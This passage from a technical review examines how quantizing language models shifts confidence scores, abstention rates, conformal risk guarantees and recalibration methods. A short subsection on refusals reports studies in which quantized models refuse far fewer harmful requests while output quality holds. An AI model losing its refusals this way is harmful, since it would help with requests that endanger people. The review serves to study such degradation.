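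### Why the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes that the labelled cases and the future cases come from the same distribution and that the model stays fixed. Quantization breaks the second assumption because it changes the confidence scores and some of the answers. The counts n and k come from the full-precision model, so the old test does not establish that the quantized model's risk is under 10%, though it may be.

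The same condition applies to prediction sets, where a system returns several possible answers and guarantees that the right one is among them with, say, 90% probability. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) studies these sets in models compressed by deleting weights. The guarantee holds for any deletion method, provided that the operator finishes compressing the model before using the labelled questions that set the threshold. By the same logic, an operator who uses labelled questions to choose between two quantizers needs new ones to set the threshold.

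A valid threshold can still produce prediction sets too large to be useful. Shihab and colleagues removed half the weights of a small Qwen model using four methods, and with all four the prediction sets contained the right label about 90% of the time. But the average set contained 8.6 of the 14 possible labels under the best method and 11.2 under the worst.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, reach a similar result for systems that round the scores themselves before sending them over slow links. Recomputing the threshold from the rounded scores preserves the full guarantee, but keeping the threshold from the unrounded scores weakens the guarantee by an amount they can bound when the rounding errors are small.

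Worst-case bounds on the change in confidence are hard to use for rounded weights. If no confidence score moves by more than ε and no answer changes, then under the old threshold the decision to answer or abstain can change only where the original confidence was within ε of that threshold. But ε is the largest movement, and a few scores can move a long way. In the 6-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, the confidence of one correct answer fell from 0.82 to 0.31. This makes ε at least 0.51, so the bound can't rule out changed decisions across most of the confidence scale.

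An operator who still has both versions can get a more practical bound without new labels. Run both systems on the same questions, and let d be the share of questions on which the quantized system gives an answer that the old system did not give, either because the old system abstained or because it answered differently. Every wrong answer from the quantized system is either one of these new answers or a mistake that the old system also made. If the old system had risk r and coverage c, and the new coverage is c′, the new risk is at most

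(rc + d) / c′.

If the full-precision model has a risk of 5%, both versions have a coverage of 70%, and the quantized model gives new answers on 2% of questions, the quantized model's risk cannot exceed 7.9%. The bound is much less useful for strict targets. If the original risk is 1% and coverage is 40%, new answers on just 1% of questions could raise the risk to 3.5%.

### Four kinds of change

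The table shows what happens if the operator keeps the cost threshold, resets the coverage threshold using the quantized model's scores, or resets the risk threshold using newly labelled answers from that model.

| Change after quantization | Cost threshold, kept | Coverage threshold, reset | Risk threshold, reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence falls evenly | The system abstains on answers worth giving | Old coverage and old risk return | Old coverage returns, apart from sampling error |
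| Confidence rises on wrong answers | The system gives answers that cost more than abstaining | Coverage meets the target, but risk is usually higher | Risk stays within the limit, but coverage is usually lower |
| Answers change order | The system gives some answers it should withhold and withholds some it should give | Coverage meets the target, but risk is higher if wrong answers moved up | Risk stays within the limit, but coverage is lower if wrong answers moved up |
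| Answers flip | Costs rise if right answers above the threshold become wrong | Risk rises if the new mistakes have high confidence | Coverage falls if the new mistakes have high confidence |

If the operator keeps the original threshold, a uniform drop in confidence lowers coverage, and higher confidence on wrong answers raises it. Reordering and flips may leave coverage unchanged, as in the 1,000-question example. Resetting the threshold every week to maintain a fixed coverage would also hide the first two changes, because coverage would stay constant regardless of what happened to the errors.

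### Thresholds set at the deployed precision

In the ARC-Challenge test from *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem and colleagues randomly split the data into two halves 500 times. For each split, they used the Clopper-Pearson bound to choose among 100 thresholds, with a risk limit of 10% at 95% certainty. The confidence score was the probability of the chosen option. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of splits in which more than 10% of the answers given on the test half were wrong.

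| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Coverage | Average risk | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 87.4 | 84.9 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8-bit | 86.3 | 81.3 | 7.0 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | 84.6 | 75.6 | 6.9 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16-bit | 82.4 | 69.5 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8-bit | 81.8 | 70.2 | 6.8 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 79.3 | 61.8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16-bit | 77.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 9 |
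| Gemma-3-4B | 8-bit | 76.0 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4-bit | 74.1 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 15 |

The limit held on average, but coverage fell at 4 bits. Qwen lost 9.3 points and Llama lost 7.7. Gemma lost four-fifths of its coverage, although its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points.

Gemma's figure probably overstates the damage to its confidence. Coverage of 5.8% is about 34 of the 586 questions in each half, barely more than the minimum of 29 error-free answers that the bound requires. In many splits, perhaps no threshold passed. A larger labelled set might have let the 4-bit model answer more questions. In another experiment by Salem and colleagues, 16-bit Llama could answer 27.7% of the ARC questions with a threshold set on 50 labelled questions and 70.4% with one set on 500.

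The test error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 8 to 15% of splits, more often than the intended 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small number of labelled questions, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. A likelier reason is that they tried 100 thresholds without dividing δ by 100. Chance also contributes, because the measured error rate on a few hundred test answers can exceed 10% when the true rate is below it. Neither problem comes from quantization, and the 16-bit models also exceeded the limit in 9 to 11% of splits.

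### Old thresholds on a changed model

Salem and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change of precision because the scores shift. However, they set a new threshold for each precision, so their results do not show what happens when an operator keeps the old one. The same scores and splits would be enough to test that, by applying the 16-bit model's threshold to the 8-bit and 4-bit versions and reporting coverage and risk.

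They did run this kind of test for a change of prompt. With the usual prompt, Qwen3-4B answered 86.9% of the questions at a risk of 7.3%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold gave 67.4% coverage and 20.3% risk, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the risk to 6.7% but cut coverage to 36.0%. With a third prompt, written in formal academic language, the risk stayed within the limit at 7.8% under the old threshold.

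The paper attributes the failure to the model's greater uncertainty under the reasoning prompt. This explains the lower coverage, but on its own it should have made the accepted answers safer. The model's accuracy must also have fallen, because the wrong answers that passed the threshold made up 13.7% of all questions (0.674 × 0.203), more than the 12.6% it got wrong in total with the usual prompt. This is only an analogy for quantization, which may disturb a model much less than a new prompt does, but it shows that a drop in coverage doesn't mean the remaining answers are safe.

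The closest evidence on quantization itself comes from a task with a built-in threshold. Yang and colleagues asked eight models whether a passage contained the answer to a question, using SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark in which some questions have no answer. With two options, a model answers "answerable" when that option's probability exceeds 0.5, so the threshold stays the same after quantization. With 4-bit GPTQ and Wikipedia sample text, the share of questions labelled answerable changed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The best choice of sample text reduced this change to 10.0 points.

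One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounts for much of that. Without it, the average for the best sample text falls from 10.0 points to 0.9, which implies that the share of answerable questions moved by about 73 points in that model. In the other seven models, the decision still changed on 6.4% of questions, but the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out, so an operator who watched only the share would have missed them.

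With Wikipedia text, the small model cannot explain the whole shift. Even if its share had moved by the full 100 points, the other seven models' shares would have had to move by at least 11.7 points on average to produce the overall figure. These results measure how often the models chose to answer, so they don't show how often the answers were wrong.

The same study suggests that the effect of keeping the full-precision threshold depends on the quantizer. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, average confidence at full precision was 84.2% on right answers and 70.7% on wrong ones. GPTQ with sample text from question-answering data lowered these to 80.6% and 68.2%. With bitsandbytes, they were 83.5% and 71.0%. Both methods narrowed the 13.5-point gap between right and wrong answers by about one point. With the old threshold, the GPTQ models would probably answer noticeably fewer questions,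 while the bitsandbytes models would answer about as many as before and make more mistakes. Those extra mistakes would be harder to notice than a drop in coverage.

### Noticing an unannounced change

An operator who rents a model from another company may not know that its precision has changed. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, tested a way to detect this using only the model's outputs. After each answer, they asked the model roughly 50 yes/no questions, such as whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. They trained a linear classifier on these probabilities to tell which version of the model had responded.

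On reading-comprehension questions, the classifier distinguished 4-bit from 32-bit versions of two Llama 3 models with an AUROC of 0.99 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger. AUROC here measures how well a score separates the two versions of a model, rather than correct answers from incorrect ones. Confidence scores and token probabilities had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.67, and semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.71.

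Those figures are for identifying the source of a single response. An operator's task is easier, because someone who has saved 200 old responses can compare them with 200 new ones. With that many, the AUROC of 0.61 that token probabilities reached for the larger model would be almost four standard errors from 0.5, enough to reveal the change. But the larger model's confidence after seeing its own answer had an AUROC of 0.50, so collecting more responses would hardly help.

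The operator may find it simpler to save a fixed set of questions and ask them again regularly, with greedy decoding. If a change of precision alters 5% of the answers, as the step from 16 to 8 bits did for Qwen3-0.6B, the chance that at least one of 100 answers will differ is more than 99%. If it alters only 1%, the operator needs about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. Differences in how a server runs the same model can also occasionally change an answer, so the operator should first repeat the test on the unchanged model to see how often that happens.

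A detected change may be harmless. Sam and colleagues' classifier separated 16-bit from 32-bit versions almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.97, although developers usually release models at 16 bits. An alarm is a reason for the operator to check the threshold. If the threshold is meant to limit risk, that check requires labelled answers from the model now in use.

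## Models that say they do not know

In many systems, the model itself abstains, without a confidence threshold, by writing "I don't know" or choosing an option such as "unknown". Lower confidence need not make such a model abstain more, because the abstaining reply is also one of its possible outputs. The effect depends on how much quantization changes the probability of that reply relative to the probabilities of the answers.

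### One more reply among the answers

Suppose a model can answer A, B or "unknown". Under greedy decoding, it abstains when "unknown" has the highest logit. On question 1, the logits for A, B and "unknown" are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.6, so the model answers A. On question 2, they are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.5, so it abstains. The table gives the three probabilities, in the same order, before and after some changes.

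| Change | Question 1 | Reply | Question 2 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53, 0.12, 0.35 | A | 0.29, 0.24, 0.48 | unknown |
| Temperature doubled | 0.44, 0.21, 0.36 | A | 0.31, 0.28, 0.40 | unknown |
| "Unknown" logit up by 0.6 | 0.41, 0.09, 0.50 | unknown | 0.21, 0.17, 0.62 | unknown |
| "Unknown" logit down by 0.6 | 0.63, 0.14, 0.23 | A | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | A |

Doubling the temperature lowers the top probability on both questions but changes neither reply. Shifting only the "unknown" logit by 0.6 in either direction changes one reply. When the shift turns the reply to question 1 into an abstention, the top probability falls only from 0.53 to 0.50, so average confidence would not reveal the change.

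If the model samples its replies, flattening does affect how often it abstains, but lower confidence does not always lead to more abstention. On question 2, the chance of "unknown" falls from 48% to 40%.

Confidence and abstention are still connected in practice. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. A model's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than question difficulty did. They also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it.

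That experiment supports the competition account because Kumaran and colleagues built the intervention by contrasting questions on which the best answer was far ahead of the abstaining option with questions on which it was barely ahead. The intervention therefore moved probability between answering and abstaining. Rounding the weights may or may not do the same. Models also differ in how likely they are to abstain. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the abstaining option only 4% of the time, and the study left it out of the analysis.

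The prompt also affects how often models abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an "unknown" option to true/false logic questions. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. They chose an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" almost as often when it replaced "unknown". Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, compared with 79% of all the questions. So they tended to abstain on harder questions, but most of their abstentions replaced a correct answer. Adding the option had little effect on questions with four choices.

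### Quantized models that abstain more

*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) provides the broadest test of needed and needless abstention in quantized models. It uses BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 questions about social stereotypes, each with an "unknown" option. A typical question describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which of them is the engineer. Choosing "unknown" counts as appropriate abstention if the text doesn't specify, and as over-abstention if the text identifies the woman as the engineer. Half of BBQ's questions leave the answer unspecified, and the other half provide it.

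The study covered ten models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 families, with 135 million to 12 billion weights. Each ran at 16 bits and in five quantized versions, for a total of 50 quantized configurations. Three versions rounded only the weights, one each to FP8, 8-bit integers (INT8) and 4-bit integers (INT4). The other two, called dynamic, also rounded the numbers passed between layers. The results are averages over five wordings of the prompt.

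The quantized model gave fewer biased replies than the original in 26 of the 50 configurations, and needless abstentions increased in 20 of those 26. This is partly arithmetic, because every reply is either correct, biased, a needless abstention or some other error. If accuracy hardly changes, a drop in biased replies must be matched by a rise in needless abstentions or other errors. Still, the finding shows that a model's bias score can fall because it answers less often.

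The largest change was in SmolLM2 1.7B under dynamic INT8. Biased replies fell by 15.07 percentage points, while over-abstention rose by 15.95 points and appropriate abstention by 11.31. Accuracy fell only from 43.31% to 42.87%, but appropriate abstentions count as correct, so right answers to answerable questions must have dropped by about 11.75 points. Since all these rates are shares of the whole benchmark, accuracy on the answerable half fell by about 23 points.

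The same conversion gives a rise in abstention of about 32 points on answerable questions, where "unknown" is wrong, and 23 points on unanswerable ones. The quantized model chose "unknown" more often on both kinds of question but did not get better at detecting missing information.

Random guessing cannot explain the change. Guessing would move accuracy towards 33%, so with a loss of 0.44 points, only about 4% of replies could have become random. The "unknown" option gained 27 points in total, so something must have favoured it systematically, as in the third row of the toy example. However, the model was already weak, and dynamic INT8 rounds activations as well as weights, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to weight quantization alone.

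By contrast, when Paxton and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3 1.7B to INT4, biased replies rose by 3.2 points and over-abstention fell, in all 11 categories of BBQ and with all five prompts. Accuracy dropped from 68.25% to 64.77%.

Over-abstention moved in the same direction with all five prompts in only 13 of the 50 configurations. About three would do so by chance if the direction were a coin toss for each prompt, so some of the effects are real. For most configurations, though, whether quantization raised or lowered over-abstention depended on the wording of the prompt. For SmolLM2 under dynamic INT8, over-abstention rose with all five prompts, but the rise ranged from 4 to 32 points.

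Another test removed "unknown" from questions on which the models had chosen it, so they had to choose between the two people. The INT4 models' split between the two typically differed from the original models' by only about one percentage point per category. This fits the idea that quantization can change how strongly a model favors "unknown" without changing the balance between the other two answers, although category averages could hide changes in individual answers that cancel out.

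### Quantized models that abstain less

In an earlier study of BBQ, *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on 12,148 of the questions where "unknown" is correct. They rounded only the weights, to 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and sampled five replies per question at a low temperature. The share of "unknown" replies fell at each step in all three models, and the average dropped from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits.

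Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization selectively damages the ability to withhold judgment, so that models fall back on stereotypes from their training data. Their averages fit nearly as well with a simpler explanation, that quantization makes some replies random. The last column below shows what would happen if the 16-bit models replaced 31% of their replies with random picks among the three options.

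| Reply | 16 bits | 3 bits | 16 bits with 31% random replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| Stereotypical answer | 17.5% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Other answer | 6.1% | 12.7% | 14.5% |

The replies that were no longer abstentions split almost equally between the two answers, with about two points more stereotyping than random replies would produce. A model that abstains on three-quarters of the questions has many abstentions to lose, so almost any damage will lower that rate. The test has no answerable questions, so it cannot show whether needless abstention also fell.

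Most of the harm appeared at 3 bits. Depending on the model, the 4-bit version gave the stereotypical answer at least once on 2.2% to 5.6% of the questions where the 16-bit version never gave it in five tries. The 3-bit version did so on 6.0% to 21.1% of them.

Models seem to keep abstaining after quantization when they originally gave abstention a much higher probability than any other answer. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions. Fewer than 1% of replies changed on a dataset where the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, compared with 21% of the most uncertain replies on BBQ.

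Most of those BBQ changes were not changes in abstention, though. Hua and colleagues counted the option whose text had the highest length-normalized probability as the model's answer, and "unknown" had almost no probability by that measure on BBQ. The typical entropy was 0.63 of the maximum, the value for an even split between two of three options (ln 2 / ln 3). Rath and Maliakkal asked for a single letter and got "unknown" three-quarters of the time. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so whether a model appears to abstain at all can depend on how its answer is read out.

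### Scoring abstention in free text

When a model writes its own reply, a judge has to decide whether it abstained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label each reply. It counts any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that asks for clarification or points out a false assumption. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including BBQ, with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly and others that it should.

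The labels give three scores. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 10 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60%, its precision 86% and its F1 0.71. If quantization raises those counts to 75 and 40, recall rises to 75%, but precision drops to 65% and F1 to 0.70. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because the models they tested rarely abstained needlessly. Given what happened to SmolLM2, it is risky to assume the same of a quantized model.

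The judge's errors also distort comparisons. On replies that people had labelled, it found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. With its overall accuracy of 88%, this implies that it wrongly flags about 9% of ordinary answers. A true change of 10 points in the abstention rate would then be measured as about 7.4 points. If quantization changed how a model expresses uncertainty, the judge could also register a change in behaviour when only the wording had changed.

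No published run of AbstentionBench seems to compare quantized models with their originals. Such a comparison would be useful because accuracy predicts abstention poorly in the existing results. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 78% accuracy and 66% abstention recall, while DeepSeek R1 Distill, a version trained to reason, averaged 81% and 46%. A quantized model may therefore keep its accuracy but lose some of its ability to abstain. The closest substitute is the SQuAD 2.0 test by Yang and colleagues, in which quantization changed how often models labelled a question answerable.

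An operator also has less control over a model that abstains by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that such a model offers only one combination of risk and coverage, whereas varying a confidence threshold gives a whole risk-coverage curve. They found that one method of training models to abstain produced almost the same coverage even when they changed the reward for abstaining. If quantization changes the model's risk or coverage, the operator has no threshold to adjust in response.

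Zhang and colleagues also explain how to compare such models fairly. A model that abstains more will usually make fewer mistakes, even if it abstains at random. To test whether a quantized model chooses its abstentions well, one can set a confidence threshold at which the full-precision model answers the same share of questions, then compare the two models' error rates.

### Refusals of harmful requests

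Quantization can sharply reduce how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized versions of six models with their baselines. In nine of the quantized versions, refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality improved or fell by no more than two points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The largest drop in refusals was in Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ.

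These results are weak evidence about "I don't know" replies because refusing a harmful request is a separate decision from admitting ignorance. A model could comply with more harmful requests and still admit when it lacks an answer. In Kadadekar's data, changes in confidence and entropy were almost uncorrelated with the loss of refusals (absolute correlations below 0.09). AbstentionBench excludes safety refusals for a similar reason.

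The two behaviours may still share some internal mechanisms. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied Qwen3-4B with pairs of questions that differed only in the reason to abstain: an ambiguous question, a made-up person or thing, or a harmful request. For each reason, they took the average difference in the model's internal activations as a direction. Adding or subtracting the direction for one reason also changed how often the model abstained for the others.

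Damage to a shared component could therefore weaken both refusals and admissions of ignorance, but Itai and colleagues did not test quantized models. Kadadekar measured the refusal direction after quantization and found it nearly parallel to the original (cosine similarity above 0.97), even in models that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. An intact direction would thus not show that a quantized model still abstains.

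## Restoring useful confidence in a quantized model

An operator can rescale a quantized model's confidence or try to improve how it ranks answers. Rescaling makes the confidence match the share of right answers, which is necessary when the threshold for answering is calculated from the relative harm of wrong answers and abstentions, but it leaves the answers in nearly the same order. To answer more questions at the same risk, the operator needs a score that better separates right answers from wrong ones, or a model that was degraded less by quantization.

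### Rescaling the numbers

Logistic recalibration, or Platt scaling, starts from labelled answers that the quantized model has given. The operator fits

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αz + β))),

where z is the raw score, such as the log-odds of the confidence, and α and β are two numbers that make p fit the labels as closely as possible. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.3, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.76 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.53. The order stays the same as long as α is positive. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, so it can follow any increasing shape. It gives tied confidence to all answers on the same step, but it cannot move an answer above one that used to rank higher.

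Khan and Allan Kevin T used half of their questions to fit a logistic function from entropy to confidence, then tested it on the other half. For the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, ECE fell from 0.181 to 0.032, while the AUROC of the entropy stayed at 0.682. Recalibration made the confidence values accurate, but entropy remained a weak way to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

For Qwen3-1.7B, the map from entropy alone left an ECE of 0.073, while a map from three features (entropy, the highest probability and the gap between the top two options) reduced it to 0.021. Combining features can reorder answers because the result no longer depends on a single score, but it made no useful difference to AUROC here, which was 0.765 with the three features and 0.767 with entropy alone.

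Temperature scaling also corrects the confidence level at 4 bits. Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model on each benchmark. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, models quantized using GPTQ with Wikipedia sample text had an average ECE 0.015 higher than the full-precision models before scaling and 0.048 lower afterward. The full-precision models evidently had no fitted temperature, so much of the improvement must come from correcting overconfidence already present before quantization. Scaling changed no answers, so it could not undo any answer flips caused by quantization.

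Yang and colleagues also tried more flexible maps, which adjust each option's score separately and can therefore change the answers. On ARC-Challenge, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), four of these maps raised the quantized models' average accuracy from 62% to about 80%. Full-precision accuracy was only 65%, so the maps did more than undo the effects of quantization, and probably learned regularities in the benchmarks' answers. Agreement with the full-precision models fell from 79% to about 68%. Such maps are therefore a poor choice for an operator who wants the quantized model to behave like the original, even if they raise accuracy on a test set.

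A logistic map has only two parameters, so a few hundred labelled answers may be enough to fit it. With 500 answers, even the overall accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, which limits the map's precision. Isotonic regression is more flexible and, according to *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), tends to overfit small labelled sets.

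*BAS* (2026) reports more encouraging results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Isotonic regression reduced ECE from 60–90% to low single digits, and in the one model tested with different amounts of labelled data, small sets gave most of the improvement. The models must have answered most questions wrongly to be that overconfident before calibration. Giving every answer the same low confidence would also have produced a low ECE, so the result does not show that small sets are enough when accuracy is higher.

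Labels may be unnecessary if the operator has a reference model. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model to correct overconfidence in a version that developers have trained further, for example to follow instructions. An earlier method fitted a temperature using only questions on which the two models agree, because matching them on disagreements can push the temperature too high. *SupportCal* includes the disagreements, but gives more weight to those where the reference models offer some support. The full-precision model could serve as the reference for its quantized copy, and the flips would be the disagreements. At best, though, the copy would recover the original's confidence, including its overconfidence.

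### Temperature on a few decision tokens

Models on phones and laptops often have to choose from a short list, such as "yes" and "no" or the ratings 1 to 5. Sparrenberg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference*, let the model generate a single token from such a list. They apply temperature scaling to the logits of these decision tokens alone, so the tokens' probabilities sum to one. They don't use sampling, so small changes from quantization show up directly in the probabilities.

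Researchers tested Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized to 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, on three tasks with numerical answers and one with categorical answers. They judged 4 bits the best choice, especially with a few solved examples in the prompt, and in some tasks the quantized models matched or beat GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Good task performance does not show whether a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, and changing the temperature does little or nothing to improve that separation.

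Restricting the list to decision tokens can also hide damage. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.01 and everything else 0.96, the restricted probability of "yes" is 0.75. A badly quantized model that no longer follows the format may therefore look fairly confident. Recording the total probability of the decision tokens before rescaling would reveal this without running the model again.

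### Training a soft prompt

Soft-prompt tuning freezes the quantized weights and trains vectors added to the input. Before the first layer, a model turns each token of the prompt into a vector called an embedding. Zhong and colleagues placed 256 extra vectors, or soft tokens, in front of the prompt. Soft tokens need not correspond to words, so training can adjust their values freely. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the soft tokens add about a million trainable numbers to a model with seven or eight billion frozen weights.

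Each training example contains a question, the right answer, a response from the model and a label for whether that response was right. Training adjusts the soft tokens e₁, …, e_k to minimize

L = −Σ log P(tᵢ₊₁ | q, e₁, …, e_k, t₁, …, tᵢ),

where q is the question and t₁, t₂, … are the tokens of the target text. The loss is small when the model gives each target token a high probability.

Zhong and colleagues connect this loss to calibration through a simpler loss for a single rating c, equal to −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. A wrong answer rated 0.9 has a loss of 2.30, while one rated 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. They prove that the average of this simpler loss is never below UBCE, their measure of calibration error, and conclude that reducing the loss reduces the error. The proof does not guarantee this, because UBCE can rise while the loss falls, as long as it stays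 at or below the loss.

Error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons across the same models, datasets, ratings and error measures as the paper's test of quantization. With stated confidence, UBCE fell in all 12 cases, by 19 to 52%. But with the yes/no rating, Qwen's UBCE rose in all four cases, by 40 to 53%. Some of that rise may be harmless, because extreme confidence can lower UBCE even when it is unjustified. In the two GPTQ cases, the Brier score improved by 10% and 15% while UBCE worsened by 47% and 40%. That could happen if the ratings became more cautious and better calibrated.

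Zhong and colleagues also compared soft prompts with simpler methods, using quantized Mistral on ARC-Challenge. With the yes/no rating, the Brier score was about 0.18 for the soft prompt and 0.25 for temperature scaling. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 would also score 0.25, so the fitted temperature must have flattened nearly all the ratings to that value. A logistic map would have been a stronger baseline, because its offset β can move ratings towards the actual accuracy. Isotonic regression did better than the soft prompt in one case, the stated confidence of the bitsandbytes version, where it scored 0.248 and the soft prompt scored 0.286.

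If the soft tokens are in the prompt when the model answers, they also change its answers. With bitsandbytes, Mistral's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 55.5% to 71.7%, but that dataset was part of the training material. On MMLU, which was not, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.9%, and by almost five points in computer science. An operator could avoid this by adding the soft tokens only when the model rates an answer it has already given, which takes a second pass.

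### Training an estimator of correctness

A separate network can learn to predict whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, Kurz and colleagues adapted one called the Selector to quantized models that answer questions about images. It is a two-layer network with four inputs:

- a summary of the model's internal representation of the image;
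- a similar summary of the question;
- the internal vector from which the model generates the first token of its answer;
- the joint probability of the answer's tokens, which is also the raw confidence score.

The Selector learns to predict the benchmark's score for each answer, including partial credit. Kurz and colleagues trained it on part of the VQAv2 validation set and left the quantized weights unchanged. The table shows coverage at 1% risk with the raw probability and with the Selector.

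| Model | Weights | Raw probability | Selector | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | 16-bit | 23.6% | 36.3% | 12.7 |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit MBQ | 18.0% | 32.9% | 14.9 |
| Idefics3 | 4-bit HQQ | 16.3% | 30.3% | 14.0 |
| Idefics3 | 3-bit MBQ | 7.2% | 19.7% | 12.5 |
| Idefics3 | 3-bit HQQ | 0.1% | 7.0% | 6.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 16-bit | 42.6% | 46.4% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit MBQ | 41.1% | 45.4% | 4.3 |
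| Qwen2-VL | 4-bit HQQ | 39.5% | 43.7% | 4.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit MBQ | 37.7% | 40.8% | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3-bit HQQ | 21.2% | 37.1% | 15.9 |

With 4-bit MBQ and a Selector, Idefics3 answers 32.9% of the questions at 1% risk. The full-precision model answers 23.6% using its raw probability and 36.3% with its own Selector. The comparison with 23.6% may be the relevant one for an operator with a fixed memory budget, but the 3.4-point gap between the two models with Selectors better measures how much damage from quantization remains.

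The Selector adds 12.7 points even at full precision, so most of its gain does not come from repairing quantization damage. With 4-bit MBQ it adds 14.9 points, of which only about two offset losses from quantization. With 3-bit MBQ, the gain is no larger than at full precision. The exception is Qwen2-VL with 3-bit HQQ, where the Selector adds 15.9 points instead of 3.8. Lost accuracy explained less than a quarter of that model's lost coverage, so its internal representations probably still held information about correctness that its token probabilities no longer reflected.

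A low ECE would again be misleading. With a Selector, 3-bit MBQ Idefics3 has the same 1.4% ECE as the full-precision model, but its coverage at 1% risk is only slightly more than half as high.

Kurz and colleagues also tested the Selector on questions that people wrote to fool such models and on photographs taken by blind people. It still improved coverage, but it could not prevent a collapse when the questions and images differed most from its training data.

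A similar estimator can work for text. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to Qwen3-14B that reads a question and a candidate answer and predicts whether the answer is right. They compared it with a logistic recalibration of the model's own true/false judgement. On TriviaQA, coverage was 30.9% with the add-on and 20.2% with the recalibration, and the error rate among the answers given was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. Rescaling the old score would normally improve one of these only by worsening the other. But when they applied the estimator to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, without refitting it, the system did worse than one that never answers. The study does not examine quantization, so it does not show how much such an estimator would recover at 4 bits.

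### Running the model a second time

Many people keep copies of the same model at different precisions, and the copies might disagree more often when an answer is wrong. Khan and Allan Kevin T took answers from an 8-bit copy and measured disagreement as one minus the probability that a 6-bit copy gave to each answer.

In the ranking tests, the 6-bit copy's probabilities ranked the answers about as well as the 8-bit copy's entropy, so the second pass adds very little. For Qwen3-0.6B, AUROC was 0.684 with the disagreement score, 0.682 with entropy and 0.691 with a logistic combination of confidence and disagreement. The disagreement score mostly duplicates the information in the confidence, and its rank correlation with entropy was 0.83.

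Rounding also does not seem to provide any special information. Khan and Allan Kevin T took the second opinion from three copies with random weight noise as large as the errors of 4-bit rounding. AUROC averaged 0.597 and ranged from 0.531 to 0.649, compared with 0.550 for the rounded copy. They did not test noise as small as 6-bit rounding errors, so this comparison covers only badly damaged copies.

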